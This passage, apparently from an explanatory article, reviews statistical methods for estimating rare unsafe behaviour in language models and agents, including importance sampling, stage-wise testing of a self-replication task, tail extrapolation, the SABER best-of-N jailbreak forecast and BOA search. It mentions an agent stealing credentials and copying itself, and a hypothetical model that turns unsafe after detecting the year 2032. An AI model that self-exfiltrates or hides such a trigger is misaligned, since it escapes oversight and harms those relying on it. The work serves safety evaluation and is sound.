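In the last row, the new method used about 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling because training takes the same amount of computing whether the event is rare or common. For word combinations, it began to save computing at rates of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Savings were smaller when the words could appear in any order, since the changed model then had to cover more possible sequences, and they were generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small. In 5 of 235 single-token settings, the method needed at least as many samples as ordinary sampling.

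With only 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but far too imprecise to rank two models with similar rates.

Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty. When it was too weak, the changed model produced the event in only a few ways, and the estimates were far too low. When it was too strong, many batches contained no event. Their automatic rule avoided both problems in the tests, but it relies on the weights of outputs that have already appeared. The researchers point out that these weights can't show whether the model has missed a route. In the file-deletion example, the outputs from route A all have the same weight, so checking the weights would not reveal a problem.

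This study measured words and profanity, not unsafe actions. Nobody has precise reference rates for realistic failures to check the method against. The closest comparison is an earlier method that shifts a model's internal activations, which Yang and colleagues report needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with rates around 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling also requires the token probabilities of both models, and this version requires retraining the model, so a developer can use it but an outside tester who can only send prompts cannot.

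A related problem is estimating the probability of an output that only rare inputs produce. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studied this in small models that always choose the most likely token, so only the prompt is random. Importance sampling over prompts worked better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating from it, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

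### Splitting a task at checkpoints

Some harmful tasks require an agent to pass several stages in order, such as finding credentials, copying itself to another computer and starting the copy. The probability of completing such a task is the product of the conditional probabilities at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where each p is the chance of passing that stage for an agent that has passed all the earlier ones. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 10,000 runs. A tester who starts 1,000 runs at each stage can estimate this product with a standard error of about 19% of its value. Getting the same precision from complete runs would take about 280,000 of them.

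Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examine what a tester can claim when no run passes any stage, a record they call a clean sheet. The answer depends on what happens to an agent's progress after a failed attempt. If every stage has the same small probability p of being passed and the agent makes B attempts, each a try at one stage, the chance of completing the task is approximately as follows.

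| After an unsuccessful attempt | Chance of completing k stages | Example: 4 stages, p = 0.1%, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the beginning | B × p^k | 1 in 10 billion |
| The agent keeps its progress | (B × p)^k / k! | 4 in a million |

The same stage rates can therefore lead to risks that differ by a factor of about 40,000. An agent that can save files or credentials between attempts is closer to the bottom row.

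The researchers applied this to a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every stage of a four-stage task. At 97.5% confidence, each model's 40 failures rule out any set of stage success rates that would produce them less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four rates is largest, at about 6 in 100,000, when every rate is 8.8%. That rate is also the upper limit for an event never seen in 40 ordinary trials. If the agent has to start again after each failure, its chance of completing the task in B attempts is at most (B − 3) times that product, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

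A stricter claim requires more test runs, all of them unsuccessful. If the agent must pass four stages and starts over on every attempt, the number of runs needed grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts, B, so allowing for 10,000 times as many attempts takes only 10 times as many runs. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the number of runs grows in proportion to B. To show with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completion over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 1,200 unsuccessful runs if the agent starts over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Testing complete runs instead of separate stages would take roughly 37 billion runs, even for an agent that starts over.

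Nearly all of that saving comes from multiplying the stage rates, which is the step where a shared cause produces the largest error. Suppose something in the agent's instructions makes it succeed at every stage in one deployment out of 100, and it fails every stage in the others. Separate tests of two stages would each find a 1% success rate, and multiplying those rates would give 1 in 10,000, although the true rate of passing both is 1 in 100. To rule out this error, the certificate requires that the chance of passing a stage is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run.

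Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their test does not check this condition. The condition fails if agents get better with practice, or if the prepared starting states are harder than those an agent reaches by itself. They also assume that agents can't skip a stage or find another route, and they cite earlier work showing that estimates from separate stages can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The limit of 169 attempts therefore depends on the model's assumptions, and a few complete runs that get further than the stage rates predict would be good reason to abandon the model.

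### Extrapolating from the largest observed probabilities

Some prompts are much more likely than others to draw an unsafe response, and a large deployment will include worse prompts than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst prompts will be to draw such a response. They estimate this probability for each test prompt, in some cases by sampling many responses, and then examine how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

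Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a × ln n + b

Taking the double logarithm puts the highest probabilities on a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten largest values and extend it to the size of the deployment. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

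For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an unsafe probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by two-thirds, from 13.8 at n = 100 to 9.2, 6.1, 4.1 and finally 2.7 at n = 1 million. One prompt in a million would therefore have an unsafe probability above e^−2.7, or about 6.5%. Even if the worst prompt in a 1,000-prompt test produced unsafe responses only 1 time in 10,000, some prompts in a much larger deployment could regularly cause failures.

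Small errors grow quickly as that line is extended. The forecast would fall to 2.6% if the value for one prompt in 1,000 were 1 in 20,000, and rise to 14% if it were 1 in 5,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts use only the ten largest values and so are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. An interval around the fitted line can reflect this sampling variation, but it can't show whether the line stays straight beyond the data.

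Extrapolating the line would miss a hidden trigger. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No prompt from before that year would have a raised probability of an unsafe action, so the ten largest values would give no sign of the change. Hilton argues more broadly that a failure too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely when conditions change. For this reason, he considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising.

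### SABER: from a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker can also repeat one prompt until it works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting ASR@N, the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate ASR@N, as the comparison of single attempts with best-of-50 figures showed, so SABER uses the number of successes on each prompt.

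It assumes that the success rates of individual prompts follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which it estimates from the counts. For large N, the assumption gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The value of α describes how many prompts have success rates close to zero. When α is small, many prompts are very resistant, and the remaining ones fall slowly as attempts accumulate. The version that worked best in most cases starts from the share observed after n attempts:

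ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts per prompt succeed at least once on 70% of prompts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench prompts, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points because it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

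SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, though the simpler method forecast 67.0% in the same case.

The study also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. A ranking based on single attempts would be wrong for an attacker who makes even 15 attempts, however many prompts the tester used.

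Feng and colleagues calculate an interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the forecast. If α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.04, the interval around the 88% forecast is about 86% to 90%. This calculation treats the observed 70% as exact. If the 159 prompts are a sample from a larger pool, that 70% has a margin of about 7 points, which alone would give the forecast a margin of nearly 3 points.

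The interval also assumes that the Beta distribution is correct. The researchers report that a goodness-of-fit check supports it, but a hundred attempts can't distinguish a prompt that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that never does. Under a Beta distribution, no prompt is completely safe, and ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Extending the example to a million attempts gives a forecast of 99.2%, but if a tenth of the prompts can never succeed, the true figure can't be above 90%. SABER's main test covered a tenfold extrapolation, so it doesn't show whether a forecast 10,000 times beyond the data would be accurate.

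### The case for searching instead of sampling

Ordinary sampling mostly produces outputs that are likely for the model. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, argue that agent tests should search for unsafe behaviour instead. Many benchmarks run each task once, always taking the model's most likely token, although deployed agents usually choose tokens at random. Training teaches models to refuse, so unsafe runs tend to be possible but unlikely, and a test that covers only the most typical run will miss them.

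The BOA system treats the possible runs of an agent as a tree. It extends each branch a few tokens at a time, carries out any tool calls, and has a judge score the branches. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that look most likely to become unsafe. It drops branches whose probability falls below a chosen fraction of the typical probability for an output of the same length. The cut-off depends on length because every long text is individually improbable.

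The ideal result is a safety score:

S = (total probability of safe runs above the cut-off) / (total probability of all runs above the cut-off)

A score of 1 means that no run above the cut-off is unsafe, but runs below it may still be. Suppose the runs above the cut-off account for 40% of the model's probability, and unsafe runs make up 1 of those 40 percentage points. The score is then 39/40, or 97.5%. The other 60% belongs to runs the search never examined, so the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 1% to 61%.

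The unexamined share can be large even after a long search. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a thousand such texts would account for less than 3% of the total probability. The probabilities of the unsafe runs a search finds still add up to a lower limit on the true rate, provided the judge is right about those runs.

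In the experiments, Lin and colleagues define the score differently, as the share of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. The search concentrates on areas where unsafe behaviour seems most likely, so the score doesn't estimate how often the agent misbehaves in use, and it may be much lower than the share of ordinary runs that would be safe.

Across four open models and 72 prompts, BOA found unsafe runs on some prompts where the most likely output was safe. On prompts where all four models had passed the standard test, Llama-3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88. These results support the argument against judging an agent by one run. But the experiments compared BOA only with taking the most likely token, not with repeated random sampling. For most of the models, BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. Twenty ordinary runs would have a 64% chance of revealing an unsafe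 action with a 5% rate, and would also give an unbiased estimate of that rate.

The highest overall scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 70B. The paper gives no intervals, but with 72 prompts the standard error of each average could be as high as 0.06, so these two models belong in the same band. The search also generated about 93,000 tokens per prompt for the smallest model, largely because of invalid tool calls and retries, but only about 1,100 for the largest. A model can score better when the search explores less of its behaviour.

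### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the tester needs | Main assumption | How far to trust the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | Enough trials | Independent trials and an accurate judge | Reliable, but with no failures the upper limit can't go below about 3/n |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities and a changed model | The changed model covers every important route to the event | Can be far too narrow, with no warning in the data |
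| Checkpoint splitting | Prepared states at each stage | Stage rates are never higher in deployment than in the test | Valid if the assumption holds, but the test does not check it |
| Extrapolation from the largest probabilities | Unsafe probabilities for many prompts | The tail stays on the fitted line | Can't account for a change in the tail beyond the data |
| SABER | Repeated attempts on each prompt | Success rates follow a Beta distribution | Covers uncertainty in α only |
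| BOA | Token probabilities and an environment that can branch | The search reaches the important unsafe runs | No interval, but the unsafe runs it finds give a lower limit |

Only ordinary trials give an upper limit that doesn't depend on assumptions about behaviour the tester has never seen. The other methods are most useful for deciding where to look, or for judging whether a rate is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. An importance sampling estimate of 1 in 10 million should replace the limit from ordinary trials in a safety claim only if the tester has separate evidence that the changed model covers all the important routes to the unsafe action.

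Ordinary trials can provide some of that evidence when the rate is not too low. In the file-deletion example, the changed model that nearly missed route B gave an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while the true rate was 1 in 10,000. A test of 30,000 ordinary trials would produce 0.3 unsafe actions on average at the estimated rate and 3 at the true rate. If the estimate were right, fewer than 1 in 250 such tests would produce three or more, so a tester who saw three would have strong evidence that the changed model had missed something. For an estimate of 1 in a billion, the same check would take hundreds of millions of trials.
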